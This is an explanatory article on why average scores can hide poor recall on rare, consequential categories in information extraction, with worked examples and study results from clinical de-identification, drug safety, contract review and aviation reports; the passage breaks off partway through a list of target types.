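# Worst-group robustness and average accuracy in safety-critical information extraction

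## What do average and worst-group performance mean in information extraction?

Information extraction turns running text into labelled records. A system reads a patient message, a contract or an incident report, finds the items its designers specified, and gives each a label from a fixed list, often with the words that support the label. People then search, count or act on the records instead of the text, so they may never see an item the system misses.

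Developers usually evaluate an information extraction system by its average performance, a single score over all items. Frequent labels dominate this score because items are spread unevenly across labels. Worst-group performance is the system's score on the group of items it handles worst. A change to the system can raise one score and lower the other. This matters most in safety-critical work, where missing a rare kind of item, such as a suspected serious drug reaction, can do the most harm.

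### From a message to records

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate information extraction with a news article about a rise in air fares. They fill in a template with the lead airline (United), the amount (six dollars), the follower (American Airlines) and the effective date (2006-10-26). The article gives the date only as "Thursday", so extraction can require some inference as well as copying.

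Clinical messages are messier. Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026), in *STaR-DRO*, work with messages between patients and care teams at Yale New Haven Health, under a scheme of nine labels and 38 sub-labels. In one of their examples a staff member tells a patient about an application, asks the patient to check the spam folder for an email, and asks for word if nothing arrives by a certain date. That short message yields three records:

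| Label | Sub-label | Supporting words |
|---|---|---|
| InfoGive (gives information) | Generalinformation | "I submitted application" |
| InfoGiveSDOH (gives information on social conditions that affect health) | HealthCareAccessAndQuality | "look for email from Org3 in spam mail as well" |
| PartnershipProvider (care team builds a working partnership) | maintainCommunication | "let us know if you do not receive anything" |

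Each sub-label is valid only under its own parent label, and the supporting words must be copied verbatim from the message. A system can make an error in any of the three columns.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

To score a system, an evaluator compares its records with the ones that human annotators made from the same text. Take one category *k*, meaning one label in the scheme. A true positive (TP) is a record from the system that matches an annotator's record. A false positive (FP) is a record that matches nothing, and a miss, or false negative (FN), is an annotator's record that the system failed to produce. From these counts come precision (P), recall (R) and F1:

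$$P_k=\frac{TP_k}{TP_k+FP_k}\qquad R_k=\frac{TP_k}{TP_k+FN_k}\qquad F1_k=\frac{2P_kR_k}{P_k+R_k}=\frac{2\,TP_k}{2\,TP_k+FP_k+FN_k}$$

Precision is the share of the records a system extracts that are correct, and recall is the share of the true items that it finds. The *Handbook of Natural Language Processing* compares 100% recall to "the whole truth" in the courtroom oath and 100% precision to "nothing but the truth." F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. None of these measures uses true negatives, because nobody can count all the stretches of text that a system correctly does not extract.

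Extraction scores depend heavily on what counts as a match. Fodeh and colleagues score labels, sub-labels and supporting words separately. They accept predicted supporting words that contain the annotator's words, lie inside them, or have a Jaccard similarity with them (shared words divided by all distinct words in the two) of at least 0.6. Under that rule, the single word "email" would pass as support for the second record above. Scores can also differ widely between columns, so an F1 for "extraction" means little until one knows which column it covers. With a plain instruction and no worked examples, the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached an F1 of 42.65 on supporting words and 0.00 on labels.

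### Pooling the counts or averaging the categories

With several categories, the evaluator has to combine the scores somehow. A micro-average pools the counts first and computes one score from them. A macro-average computes a score for each category and takes the unweighted mean. For recall over *K* categories:

$$R_{\text{micro}}=\frac{\sum_k TP_k}{\sum_k (TP_k+FN_k)}\qquad\qquad R_{\text{macro}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_k R_k$$

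*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) interprets macro recall as an estimate of the chance that a system correctly classifies an item drawn at random from a randomly chosen category. Micro recall estimates the same chance for an item drawn at random from the whole dataset.

Opitz also shows that micro-precision, micro-recall and micro-F1 all equal accuracy when every item gets exactly one label. This doesn't hold in extraction, because a system can miss an item without putting anything in its place, or invent one. On the same messages, again with the plain instruction, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had a pooled precision of 57.87% and a pooled recall of 72.92% on labels.

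Poor results on a small category barely lower a pooled score because the category holds few items. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) makes this point about both accuracy and micro-F1. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) shows how far micro-F1 and macro-F1 can diverge in practice, although it concerns labelling whole documents rather than extraction. On the Reuters news collection, one version of the classifier always put the common label "earn" (company earnings) in its first slot and scored 41.6 on micro-F1 but 10.9 on macro-F1. A version that tested each label separately raised macro-F1 to 38.2 and left micro-F1 almost unchanged.

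One problem with macro-averages is that the name "macro-F1" is used for two different formulas: the mean of the per-category F1 scores, and the F1 of the mean precision and mean recall. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that the two can differ by as much as 0.5. If a system has precision 1.0 and recall 0.1 on one category, and precision 0.1 and recall 1.0 on another, the first formula gives 0.18 and the second gives 0.55, even though the system is close to useless on both categories.

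Precision can also mislead because it depends on the mix of the data. Suppose a system finds eight serious reactions and also mislabels 1% of all symptom reports as serious reactions. With 900 symptom reports, it produces nine false positives and has a precision of 47%. With 1,800, it produces eighteen, and precision falls to 31% even though the system is unchanged. Recall does not depend on the mix in this way, and Opitz finds that macro recall is the only common macro-average unaffected by how frequent each category is.

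Macro-F1 can rise without any improvement in detection. According to *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014), a classifier with no useful information about a rare label maximises macro-F1 by predicting that label for every example, and maximises micro-F1 by never predicting it.

### What counts as a group

A group is any subset of the data that an evaluator scores separately. In extraction, the obvious groups are the categories. The message about the application then belongs to three groups, one for each record. Fodeh and colleagues also try grouping by sub-label and by the number of records in a message. Grouping by number of records puts the whole message in a single group.

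Evaluators can instead group results by the source of the text, such as document type, clinic, language or patient population. In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) construct a teaching example with 30 people who each contribute the same number of recordings. Overall accuracy is 71.0%, but individual accuracy ranges from 50% to 95%. When groups contribute different amounts of data, Baygin and colleagues advise reporting both the pooled result and the result that weights each group equally. This is the micro/macro distinction applied to people instead of categories.

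Researchers also form groups by combining the label with an attribute of the input. This approach comes from research on spurious correlations, which are cues that predict the label in most of the data but not in some groups. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) uses the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the crowdsourced training data, words such as "never" and "nobody" are disproportionately common in contradictions, so a model can use them to predict that label. Combining the three labels with the presence or absence of such a word gives six groups. The smallest group, in which the sentence follows from the other and contains a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. A model that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the ordinary way scored 82.5% on average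 and 65.7% on its worst group.

Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, found the same structure outside text classification, in a real extraction task. They had language models read the social-history part of clinical notes and extract whether the patient used drugs currently, in the past, or not at all. Among notes with no recorded drug use, Llama-3.1-70B, given no examples, wrongly reported use in 66.21% of those that documented drinking and 28.83% of those that did not. When the researchers deleted the mentions of alcohol, the first figure dropped to 55.17%. The mentions therefore cause some of the errors, but the drop covers less than a third of the gap, so something else about those notes must account for the rest. Among the notes that documented drinking, the error rate also differed by sex, at 71.15% for men and 53.66% for women. All of these errors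 are false positives, so a table of recall by category would not reveal this group.

Worst-group performance also depends on how the groups are chosen. Suppose a system finds four of ten serious reactions, for a recall of 40%. Eight of the ten come from English messages and two from Spanish ones, and all four that the system finds are in English. Splitting the groups by language as well gives a worst-group recall of 0% for the same system, based on only two reactions.

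### Two systems compared

Suppose a test set of patient messages contains 1,000 true items: 900 symptoms, 90 dose changes and 10 suspected serious reactions. Two systems recall them as follows.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms (900) | 96% (864 found) | 94% (846 found) |
| Dose changes (90) | 90% (81 found) | 90% (81 found) |
| Suspected serious reactions (10) | 40% (4 found) | 80% (8 found) |
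| Pooled (micro) recall | 94.9% | 93.5% |
| Macro recall | 75.3% | 88.0% |
| Worst-group recall | 40% | 80% |

A's pooled recall is 1.4 points higher than B's, but B's macro recall is nearly 13 points higher and its worst-group recall is 40 points higher. B misses 18 more symptoms than A but finds four more serious reactions. If only misses count, B is the better system when missing a serious reaction does more than four and a half times as much harm as missing a symptom.

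The pooled score does not reflect that judgement, because the whole serious category is worth only one point. A variant of A that missed all ten reactions would score 94.5% and still beat B. Macro recall gives rare categories more weight, so one serious reaction counts as much as 90 symptoms. That ratio may be closer to what a clinician would choose, but it comes from the frequencies in the test set, not from a judgement about harm. Macro recall also becomes less sensitive to failure on any one category as more categories are added. With three categories, total failure on one lowers macro recall by up to 33 points; with the 38 sub-labels of Fodeh and colleagues, it would lower it by at most 2.6.

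Worst-group recall also doesn't measure performance on the other groups. A System C that recalled 80% of the items in every group would tie with System B on worst-group recall while finding 135 fewer items, so worst-group recall should be reported with the average.

Recall also leaves out false alarms. Suppose A files five records under "serious reaction", four of them correctly, and B files twenty, eight of them correctly. Precision is 80% for A and 40% for B, but F1 for the category is 53.3% for both. A misses six reactions in ten and raises one false alarm, while B misses two in ten and raises twelve. Seeing this difference requires looking at precision and recall separately.

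### Two training objectives

The same choice arises before any evaluation, when a developer decides what training should minimise. Training works on a loss, usually cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives the correct output a lower probability. Write $L_g(\theta)$ for the mean loss on group *g* when the model has parameters $\theta$, and $\alpha_g$ for that group's share of the training examples, assuming that each example belongs to one group. The two objectives are

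$$\min_\theta \sum_g \alpha_g L_g(\theta)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_\theta\, \max_g\, L_g(\theta)$$

Ordinary training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the mean loss over all examples. This equals the average of the groups' mean losses, weighted by group frequency. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) aims to minimise the largest group loss.

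If we use the miss rate as the loss, the first objective is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.09 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.051 for System A and 0.065 for System B, so A is better by that measure. The second objective is 0.60 for A and 0.20 for B, so B is better. Serious reactions add only 0.006 to A's total, although A misses most of them. A system can miss almost every case in a category and still have a low total if that category's $\alpha_g$ is small. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) calls this pattern representation disparity. Its main example is a speech recogniser with high overall accuracy but high error on minority accents.

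Labels in real extraction schemes are skewed enough that a system can fail on a rare label with little effect on its pooled recall. In Fodeh and colleagues' data, two of the nine labels account for more than 65% of all annotations, with 930 and 839. The rarest label, for questions about social conditions that affect health, has 26. A system that missed all 26 would lose about one point of pooled recall.

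The weights $\alpha_g$ can also change over time. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups of users that started at 1,000 each with similar, high accuracy, and had users leave in proportion to the errors they encountered. Small random differences between the groups grew under repeated average-loss training, and after 500 rounds one group supplied almost no data. This mechanism requires users who can leave, so it applies more to groups defined by population than to groups defined by category.

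But the first objective does not explain every failure on a rare group. If a model can fit all its training examples, every group's training loss falls to nearly zero and the two objectives agree. Sagawa and colleagues observed this with bird photographs, where the rare groups were birds against an atypical background. Their average-loss model reached at least 99.9% training accuracy on its worst group. On new photographs, it scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. The worst-group objective did no better without stronger regularisation (limits on how closely a model can fit its training data).

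## Which rare categories matter most, and how often do current systems miss them?

In privacy, drug safety, contract review and aviation, some rare categories matter far more than their frequency suggests, and systems tested in 2026 still often miss some of them. In one hospital test, the best language models found more than 90% of identifiers overall but missed between 22% and 50% of those in a catch-all category. However, the rarest category is often not the one with the worst results. In drug safety and aviation, there are almost no results by category from strong models.

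### Identifiers in health records

A hospital that wants to share patient notes for research usually has to remove whatever could identify the patient. Under the US health privacy law, HIPAA, either an expert must determine that the risk of identification is very small, or the hospital must follow the Safe Harbor standard and remove 18 types of identifier. These include names, dates, phone numbers, medical record numbers and places smaller than a state. The list ends with a catch-all, "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code" (45 CFR 164.514). Safe Harbor does not rank the types, so leaving in a staff code violates the standard just as leaving in a name does.

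The extraction system finds each identifier and replaces it with a placeholder. Any identifier it misses stays in the shared text, and removing names alone is not enough to protect patients' identities. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, cite discharge data from Washington State that listed the hospital, diagnosis and attending physician but no names or addresses. News reports were enough to match 35 of 81 named patients to their records.

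Palacios and colleagues tested eight language models on 100 notes from the children's cancer service at Texas Children's Hospital, in which annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. Dates make up 72.1% of these, so overall recall mostly reflects how well a model finds dates. When the instructions listed the 18 identifier types, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached an overall recall of 96.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 93.1%. The best models' recall was only 50% to 78% on the catch-all type, "Other Unique ID", and 69% to 99% on places.

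Stanford's TiDE, an older system that combines hand-written patterns with a trained name-finder, varied even more across categories. It found every medical record number but only 47.9% of phone numbers and 15.7% of other unique identifiers. It would do better in normal use, because the researchers switched off its list of each patient's known identifiers to make the comparison with the language models fair.

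Many of the language models' misses were identifiers that mean something only locally. In one run, Sonnet 4.6 missed 211 identifiers, including 61 local ones, mostly building names and abbreviations such as "TCH" for the hospital. When the researchers named four kinds of local identifier in the instruction, these misses fell from 61 to 13. Recall on Other Unique ID rose from 54.8% to 79.1%, but overall recall rose only from 95.8% to 97.5%, and precision fell from 88.1% to 80.7%. Someone looking only at the overall scores could easily have rejected the change. The researchers chose the four kinds by studying errors on these same notes, so the gain may be smaller on new notes.

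Locations are hard in other data too. *SHIELD* (2026) introduces a set of 1,381 clinical notes with 10,229 marked identifiers in nine categories. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a macro recall of 90% on these notes, but none of the four language models tested exceeded 66% on locations.

*A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) reports an even higher overall recall of 98.9% on 889 identifiers in nursing notes, with about ten missed. The overall figure doesn't show which types those ten belong to. The language model did most of the detection, and a separate name-finder added places. When asked to check its own findings, the language model threw out a quarter of the true identifiers.

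### Serious reactions in drug-safety reports

Drug companies receive accounts of possible side effects from patients, doctors and the medical literature. Extraction turns each account into a case report that records the patient, the drug, the reaction and the outcome. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received more than two million such reports in 2025, nearly three times the 2011 figure, according to *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (2026).

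Reactions that are both serious and unexpected are the category with a legal deadline. For marketed drugs, US regulation 21 CFR 314.80 gives the manufacturer 15 calendar days to report one to the FDA. "Serious" covers outcomes such as death, a threat to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability and birth defects. "Unexpected" means the drug's current labelling does not list the reaction. In clinical trials, 21 CFR 312.32 shortens the limit to seven days for unexpected fatal or life-threatening reactions. The 15 days for marketed drugs run from when the company first receives the information, even if the reaction is overlooked in a long message.

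This category is harder to extract than a phone number because no particular words mark it. Liver failure may be a listed reaction for one drug and an unexpected one for another. The system has to find the drug, the reaction and the outcome, and then a person or a program has to compare the reaction with the drug's label. If a system found each of the three items 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would find all three in only 86% of cases, and the comparison with the label could introduce further errors.

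The available evidence covers related tasks. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* describes an evaluation by Abate and colleagues in which general-purpose language models had trouble identifying which events a drug's official product summary listed. This task bears directly on whether a reaction is unexpected. The paper also describes work by Heckmann and colleagues on judging whether the drug caused the event, where the best combination of prompt and algorithm reached 63.3% agreement on the final classification. Neither result measures recall for serious, unexpected reactions.

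Published recall figures for that category are hard to find. Even for adverse events in general, *Adverse Event Extraction from Discharge Summaries* (2025) notes that few studies use electronic health records. The setting with the clearest deadline therefore has the weakest evidence on how often systems miss the cases that trigger that deadline.

### Rare clauses in contracts

Before one company buys another, the buyer's lawyers search the target's contracts for the few clauses that could cost money or restrict the business later. An uncapped liability clause, for instance, sets no upper limit on what a party may have to pay after a breach. The lawyers' duty to find these clauses comes from their obligation to the client rather than from a reporting rule.

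*CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) is a widely used dataset for extracting clauses from contracts, with 510 contracts and 13,101 marked clauses of 41 types. Some types record basic facts such as the parties' names. Others are restrictive covenants, which limit how a company can operate, or revenue risks, which can cost it money. On average, the clauses of any one type make up about 0.25% of a contract. The contracts come from filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which contain many clauses that are hard to find elsewhere, so a clause that is rare in CUAD is probably even rarer in an ordinary company's files.

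Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, gives results for all 41 types on 102 test contracts. The system is an old one, a version of the 2019 language model RoBERTa trained on CUAD. For each clause type, Tekin set the cut-off for returning a passage so as to aim for 90% recall. These eight types show the range:

| Clause type | Test contracts with the clause | Recall | Precision | Contracts without the clause that were flagged anyway |
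|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governing Law | 83 | 82.2% | 96.1% | 0.0% |
| Cap On Liability | 44 | 78.8% | 31.4% | 32.8% |
| IP Ownership Assignment | 23 | 47.5% | 22.8% | 24.1% |
| Uncapped Liability | 13 | 81.2% | 8.3% | 32.6% |
| Non-Disparagement | 7 | 91.7% | 0.6% | 100.0% |
| Third Party Beneficiary | 6 | 18.2% | 40.0% | 2.1% |
| Most Favored Nation | 3 | 100.0% | 1.5% | 27.3% |
| Source Code Escrow | 1 | 0.0% | undefined | 0.0% |

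Tekin grouped the clause types by their number of training annotations. Recall was 84.3% for the common types, 77.8% for the middle group and 77.9% for the rare ones, so it did not fall steadily as clause types became rarer. False alarms differed much more. The system returned about five passages for every true clause in the common group and 53 in the rare group. For Non-Disparagement, it flagged text in all 95 contracts that had no such clause, so it would save a lawyer very little reading.

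The system made the opposite error on Source Code Escrow clauses. None of the contracts used to set the cut-offs contained one, so the system had no cut-off for this category and never returned any passages for it. It missed all five in the one test contract that had them.

Language models appear to do far worse on some rare clauses, but the scoring rule probably explains much of this. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on CUAD's test contracts. GPT-4.1 mini had the best overall F1, at 0.644, but scored near zero on Uncapped Liability, Joint IP Ownership and Notice Period to Terminate Renewal. Tekin's much older system had recalls of 81.2%, 92.9% and 77.8% on the same three clauses.

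Liu and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it covered the whole marked passage. Tekin accepted a Jaccard similarity of 0.5, and the system in that study also returned far more text. A near-zero score in *ContractEval* may therefore mean that the model found the clause but quoted too little of it. A lawyer could recover from that error by opening the contract at the quoted line, but would not recover from a false report that no such clause exists.

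*LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) measured those two kinds of error separately by asking four language models which of the 41 clause types were present in each of the 510 contracts. Gemini 3 Flash missed 4.5% of the clause types that were present, Qwen3-32B 10.8%, GPT-5.2 11.6% and Llama-3.3-70B 18.0%. Llama still had the highest accuracy of the four, 89.0%, because most clause types are absent from most contracts and it rarely reported one that was absent. On the five numeric types, which include liability caps and minimum purchase commitments, Llama missed 52.8%.

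Even when the models found the right clause, they often got its content wrong. A second language model compared their answers with the annotators' text and judged 51% to 57% of the detected clauses wrong. The error rate was 65% to 74% for numeric terms and obligations, and 29% to 35% for dates and durations. Rare clauses also differed, with error rates averaged across the four models of 84.1% for Source Code Escrow and 48.3% for Most Favored Nation. The judge was strict, marking an answer wrong for one missing exception, and nobody checked its verdicts against human ones. The ordering of the clause types is therefore more believable than the exact rates.

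Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Good Clauses*, give F1 by field for some of the strongest models of spring 2026. They used 24 contracts with 508 labels across 26 fields. The researchers work for Onit, whose own model came first, but the differences between fields also appear among the other companies' models:

| Field | Share of Onit's training contracts with the field | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
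|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executed Date | 97.2% | 0.615 | 0.667 | 0.703 |
| Payment Period Frequency | 73.4% | 0.629 | 0.512 | 0.400 |
| Annual Contract Value | 33.1% | 0.476 | 0.250 | 0.435 |
| Renewal Notice Period | 25.1% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.750 |
| Total Contract Value | 23.0% | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

The two rarest fields in the table do not have the lowest scores, and all three models struggle with the signing date, which nearly every contract has. The perfect scores also call for caution because, if the test contracts resemble the training ones, only about six of the 24 contain a renewal notice period.

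### Technical and environmental factors in aviation narratives

The US National Transportation Safety Board publishes a narrative analysis of each accident it investigates. In *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2*, Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026) used 300 of these narratives from 2000 to 2020. Three aviation specialists marked 3,763 items in eight categories, including events, phases of flight, human factors and technical factors.

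The researchers designed these categories, so none of the categories carries a legal duty, but missing them can mislead anyone who later analyses the records. If the system drops most technical factors, an analyst who counts a component's failures across thousands of accidents will overestimate that component's reliability.

SmolLM2 has 1.7 billion parameters, which makes it tiny by current standards, and the researchers ran it in compressed form with no training on the task. Its scores say little about what a strong model would achieve. They do show how far an average can move away from the categories underneath it. The table gives recall under four kinds of prompt:

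| Category | True items | No worked example | One example | Four fixed examples | Four examples chosen by similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 1,285 | 0.0% | 21.5% | 18.9% | 19.8% |
| Phase of flight | 613 | 4.9% | 34.3% | 38.8% | 38.2% |
| Consequence | 560 | 3.6% | 44.1% | 43.0% | 44.1% |
| Hazard | 536 | 1.3% | 17.0% | 13.8% | 15.7% |
| Environmental factor | 394 | 3.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 7.1% |
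| Human factor | 212 | 2.4% | 0.0% | 15.1% | 3.3% |
| Technical factor | 154 | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Contributing factor | 9 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Adding one worked example raised micro-F1 from 3.7% to 30.8%. Some of that gain came from better formatting, since the number of answers that software could read rose from 71 to 256 out of 300. But the model found only one of the 760 environmental, human and technical factors, down from 23 before the example was added.

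Precision does not reflect this failure because it does not count missed cases. With four fixed examples, the model's precision on technical factors was 100% because its only prediction was correct, but it missed the other 153. With one example, it also had 100% precision on environmental factors, although it found only one of 394.

Nanyonga and colleagues also ran a larger model, Qwen3-8B, on 35 of the narratives. With one worked example, it reached a micro-F1 of 51.4%, compared with 35.7% for SmolLM2 on the same texts. They report only the scores for all categories combined, so it is unknown whether the larger model finds technical factors.

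### Why systems miss these categories

Rarity matters partly because it leaves a system with few examples to learn from. In the one-example aviation prompt, the worked example contained no human, technical or environmental factors, and the model reported almost none. The four fixed examples included four human factors, and recall on that category rose to 15.1%. Only one of the twelve available examples contained a technical factor, and the similarity search chose it for 26 of the 300 narratives. This fits the idea that the model copied the pattern of empty and filled categories it saw. But the researchers did not vary only the categories, so the examples may have differed in other ways that mattered.

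More examples won't help much if the system is using the wrong definition of what to look for. Sonnet 4.6 could recognise a building name, but the original instruction didn't indicate that building names count as identifiers. Adding the missing kinds of identifier to the instruction fixed most of those errors without any training. Clearer definitions are not always enough, though. Yadav and Gurugubelli's prompt specified what does not count as each numeric clause, for example that a clause denying liquidated damages is the opposite of one awarding them, but numeric clauses still had some of the highest content error rates. Yadav and Gurugubelli suggest that the models fall back on typical values learned in training, but they did not test this or run the prompt without its notes to see whether the notes helped.

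Annotators sometimes miss identifiers that the models find. The language models in the hospital test masked 414 items that the annotators had not marked, and the scoring counted each one as a false alarm. An expert reviewed 49 of these, from the ten notes with the largest disagreements, and confirmed that all were real identifiers. Marking the same terms wherever they occurred raised the count in those ten notes from 1,531 identifiers to 1,758. The review started from what the models had found, so the count still omits any identifier that both the models and the annotators missed.

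*LexGLUE* (2021), a collection of legal language tests, left out the contract dataset CUAD partly because annotators had marked some answers in both short and long forms. For the "Parties" type, one annotation might be a company's name and another a whole phrase defining how the contract refers to the parties. A system can find the right place in the contract and still lose points because its answer is the wrong length.

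The aviation study reports how consistently the three specialists judged whether a narrative contained each category, using Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Technical factors had the highest kappa, 0.858, so annotator disagreement is unlikely to explain why SmolLM2 found almost none. Environmental factors had a kappa of only 0.456, so an unclear category boundary may be part of the problem there. For contributing factors, kappa was 0.059. The three specialists never all agreed that one was present in any of the 232 narratives checked, so recall on the nine in the final reference means very little.

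Varied wording is the remaining cause. TiDE found every medical record number but missed many phone numbers, which fits this explanation because hospital notes contain pager codes and internal extensions that don't look like ordinary phone numbers. The top four language models, which can use the surrounding sentence, averaged 49 points higher than TiDE on phone numbers. Wording may also explain some of the difference between contract terms. An expiry date is usually a single value, while an obligation can depend on a condition in one sentence and an exception in another.

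These causes overlap, and none of the studies isolates one of them across a full set of categories. Tekin notes that the rare clause types in the contract results also differ from the common ones in meaning, number of passages per contract, and cut-offs, so the gap in precision cannot be attributed to frequency alone.

### What the settings have in common

Several of the most important categories are defined negatively. Safe Harbor's last type covers any identifier not included in the others. A reaction is unexpected if the label does not list it, and uncapped liability is liability without a limit. The aviation scheme uses "contributing factor" for circumstances that no other category fits better. These categories have no typical wording for a system to learn, and annotators will find them hard to apply consistently. This may explain why some rare categories are difficult while others, such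 as the renewal notice period, are easy.

The test sets are also small for the categories that matter. Only nine of CUAD's 41 clause types appear in at least 30 of the 102 test contracts and are absent from at least 30. The hospital results come from one department of one hospital, and the results by field for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from 24 contracts. The newest model with results by category in these studies is Claude Opus 4.8, in an August 2026 paper, so the figures may understate what models released since then can do. There is no comparable figure from a strong model for serious unexpected drug reactions or for technical causes in accident narratives.

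## Why give a rare category its own target, and what form should the target take?

A rare category deserves its own target when missing one of its items does much more harm than missing an ordinary item, because an average score does not register the difference. Fodeh and colleagues make the general claim that "underperformance on rare but consequential categories carries disproportionate downstream risk" in safety-critical settings. They offer this as a reason for a new training method and do not measure the risk. The argument behind the claim has four steps:

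1. A miss does more harm in some categories than in others.
2. Average performance weights each category by how often it occurs, whatever a miss in it costs.
3. A developer who trains or selects a system for its average performance can therefore end up with one that misses much of what matters most.
4. The target should therefore name the categories where a miss does the most harm.

### Does the argument hold?

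The harm of a miss depends on what the record would have changed. Overlooking a suspected liver failure may cause no delay if a nurse reads every message, but the patient may go without help if staff open only the messages that the software flags. The same category can need a strict target in one clinic and none in another, so a developer cannot infer the harm from the label. Legal duties don't determine how harmful a miss is either. Safe Harbor treats all 18 types of identifier alike, while the drug-safety rules single out reactions that are both serious and unexpected.

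Any pooled score, by definition, weights each category by how often it occurs. A macro-average weights all categories equally instead, but equal weights match the relative harm of errors in each category only by coincidence.

Choosing a system by its average does not always mean neglecting the worst misses. If one candidate has the highest recall in every category, it will be the best choice under the average or any other sensible target. Targets conflict when candidates are about equally good overall, or when a developer moves a cut-off and gains items in one category but loses them in another.

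The conclusion is also a little stronger than the steps before it justify. A weighted average, with each category's weight set by the harm of a miss, would meet the concern without a separate minimum for any category. Somebody would still have to judge how much harm a miss does in each category. The argument supports making that judgement, but it doesn't establish whether the target should include it as a weight or as a minimum score.

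### How much worse must a miss be?

System B finds four more serious reactions than System A but misses 18 more symptoms, so B is better if missing a serious reaction is more than 4.5 times as bad as missing a symptom. Few clinicians could state the exact ratio, but most could say whether it is above 4.5. A clinician unsure whether it is 20 or 200 would still choose B.

B also produces 11 more false reports of serious reactions than A, which raises the break-even ratio. If dealing with a false report is *f* times as bad as missing a symptom, the ratio becomes (18 + 11*f*)/4, which is 4.8 when *f* is 0.1 and 7.25 when *f* is 1.

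Frequency has a much larger effect. Leaving false alarms aside, the break-even ratio is

$$\frac{\text{share of symptoms}\times\text{recall lost on symptoms}}{\text{share of serious reactions}\times\text{recall gained on serious reactions}}=\frac{0.90\times0.02}{0.01\times0.40}=4.5$$

If serious reactions made up one item in 1,000 instead of ten in 1,000, and both systems kept the same recall in each category, the ratio would rise to 45. Rarity alone is therefore a reason to give a category less weight, because the same gain in recall catches fewer items. A rare category warrants protection only if each miss does enough harm to make up for that.

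### Rare, hard and consequential

A category can be rare, hard or consequential, and these properties are easy to confuse. It is rare if few items belong to it, which is a fact about the data. It is hard if a given system scores badly on it, which can change with a better model or a clearer instruction. It is consequential if missing an item does a lot of harm, which depends on how people use the records.

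Fodeh and colleagues suggest that the rare categories in their patient messages are often the clinically consequential ones, such as shared decision-making and empathetic support. Their label counts partly support this. The two most frequent sub-labels are salutations (333 annotations) and sign-offs (296), and missing these would harm hardly anyone. But the two rarest are encouraging questions (2) and positive remarks (6), and missing a positive remark is not a safety problem either. The harm they have in mind is also mostly indirect. They want to use the records to improve care and design interventions, so a miss would distort a study more often than it would delay a treatment.

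Rarity is also a poor guide to difficulty. Fodeh and colleagues name the second most frequent label in their data as one of the difficult ones. In the contract results, strong models did better on the rare renewal notice periods than on signing dates.

Each property calls for a different response. If a category is rare, collecting more examples may help. If it is hard, the developer can try clearer definitions or a stronger model. If it is consequential, it should have its own target, even if the system already does well on it. Suppose a system finds 99% of serious reactions today, and these make up 1% of items. An update that cut this to 70% would lower pooled recall by only 0.3 points, and the drop might go unnoticed without a separate target.

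### When the worst group is the wrong one to protect

Protecting whichever category has the lowest score, as a way to avoid judging harm, can go wrong when that category is hard to extract but harmless to miss. Suppose that a missed serious reaction is 50 times as harmful as any other miss, and that two systems perform as follows.

| | Share of items | Cost per miss | System P recall | System Q recall |
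|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 94% | 1 | 98% | 97% |
| Appointment requests | 5% | 1 | 80% | 90% |
| Serious reactions | 1% | 50 | 90% | 84% |
| **Worst-group recall** | | | **80%** | **84%** |
| **Expected cost per item** | | | **0.079** | **0.113** |

The expected cost is the sum, over all categories, of each category's share times its miss rate times its cost per miss. For P this is 0.94 × 0.02 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.20 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.10 × 50 = 0.079. Q has higher worst-group recall, but its expected cost is 43% higher because it misses more serious reactions. Macro recall also wrongly favors Q, with 90.3% for Q and 89.3% for P.

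P happens to have the higher pooled recall, at 97.0% against Q's 96.5%, but almost entirely because it finds more symptoms. P's cost advantage is also fairly robust. With the other costs unchanged, Q would have the lower cost only if a missed appointment request cost about eight times as much as a missed symptom.

The comparison does not rule out every worst-group target. If the developer first multiplies each miss rate by the harm of a miss, the worst figure is 5.0 for P and 8.0 for Q, both for serious reactions, so P scores better. But this requires the developer to judge harm, which the plain worst-group score seemed to make unnecessary.

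### Four kinds of target

Write $w_k$ for category *k*'s share of the items, $m_k$ for its miss rate and $c_k$ for the cost of one miss. Leaving false alarms aside for the moment, the developer can aim for any of the following:

- **Expected cost:** minimise $\sum_k w_k c_k m_k$.
- **Worst-group score:** minimise $\max_k m_k$.
- **Floors:** minimise $\sum_k w_k m_k$ among systems with $m_k \le u_k$ for every named category, where $u_k$ is the highest miss rate allowed.
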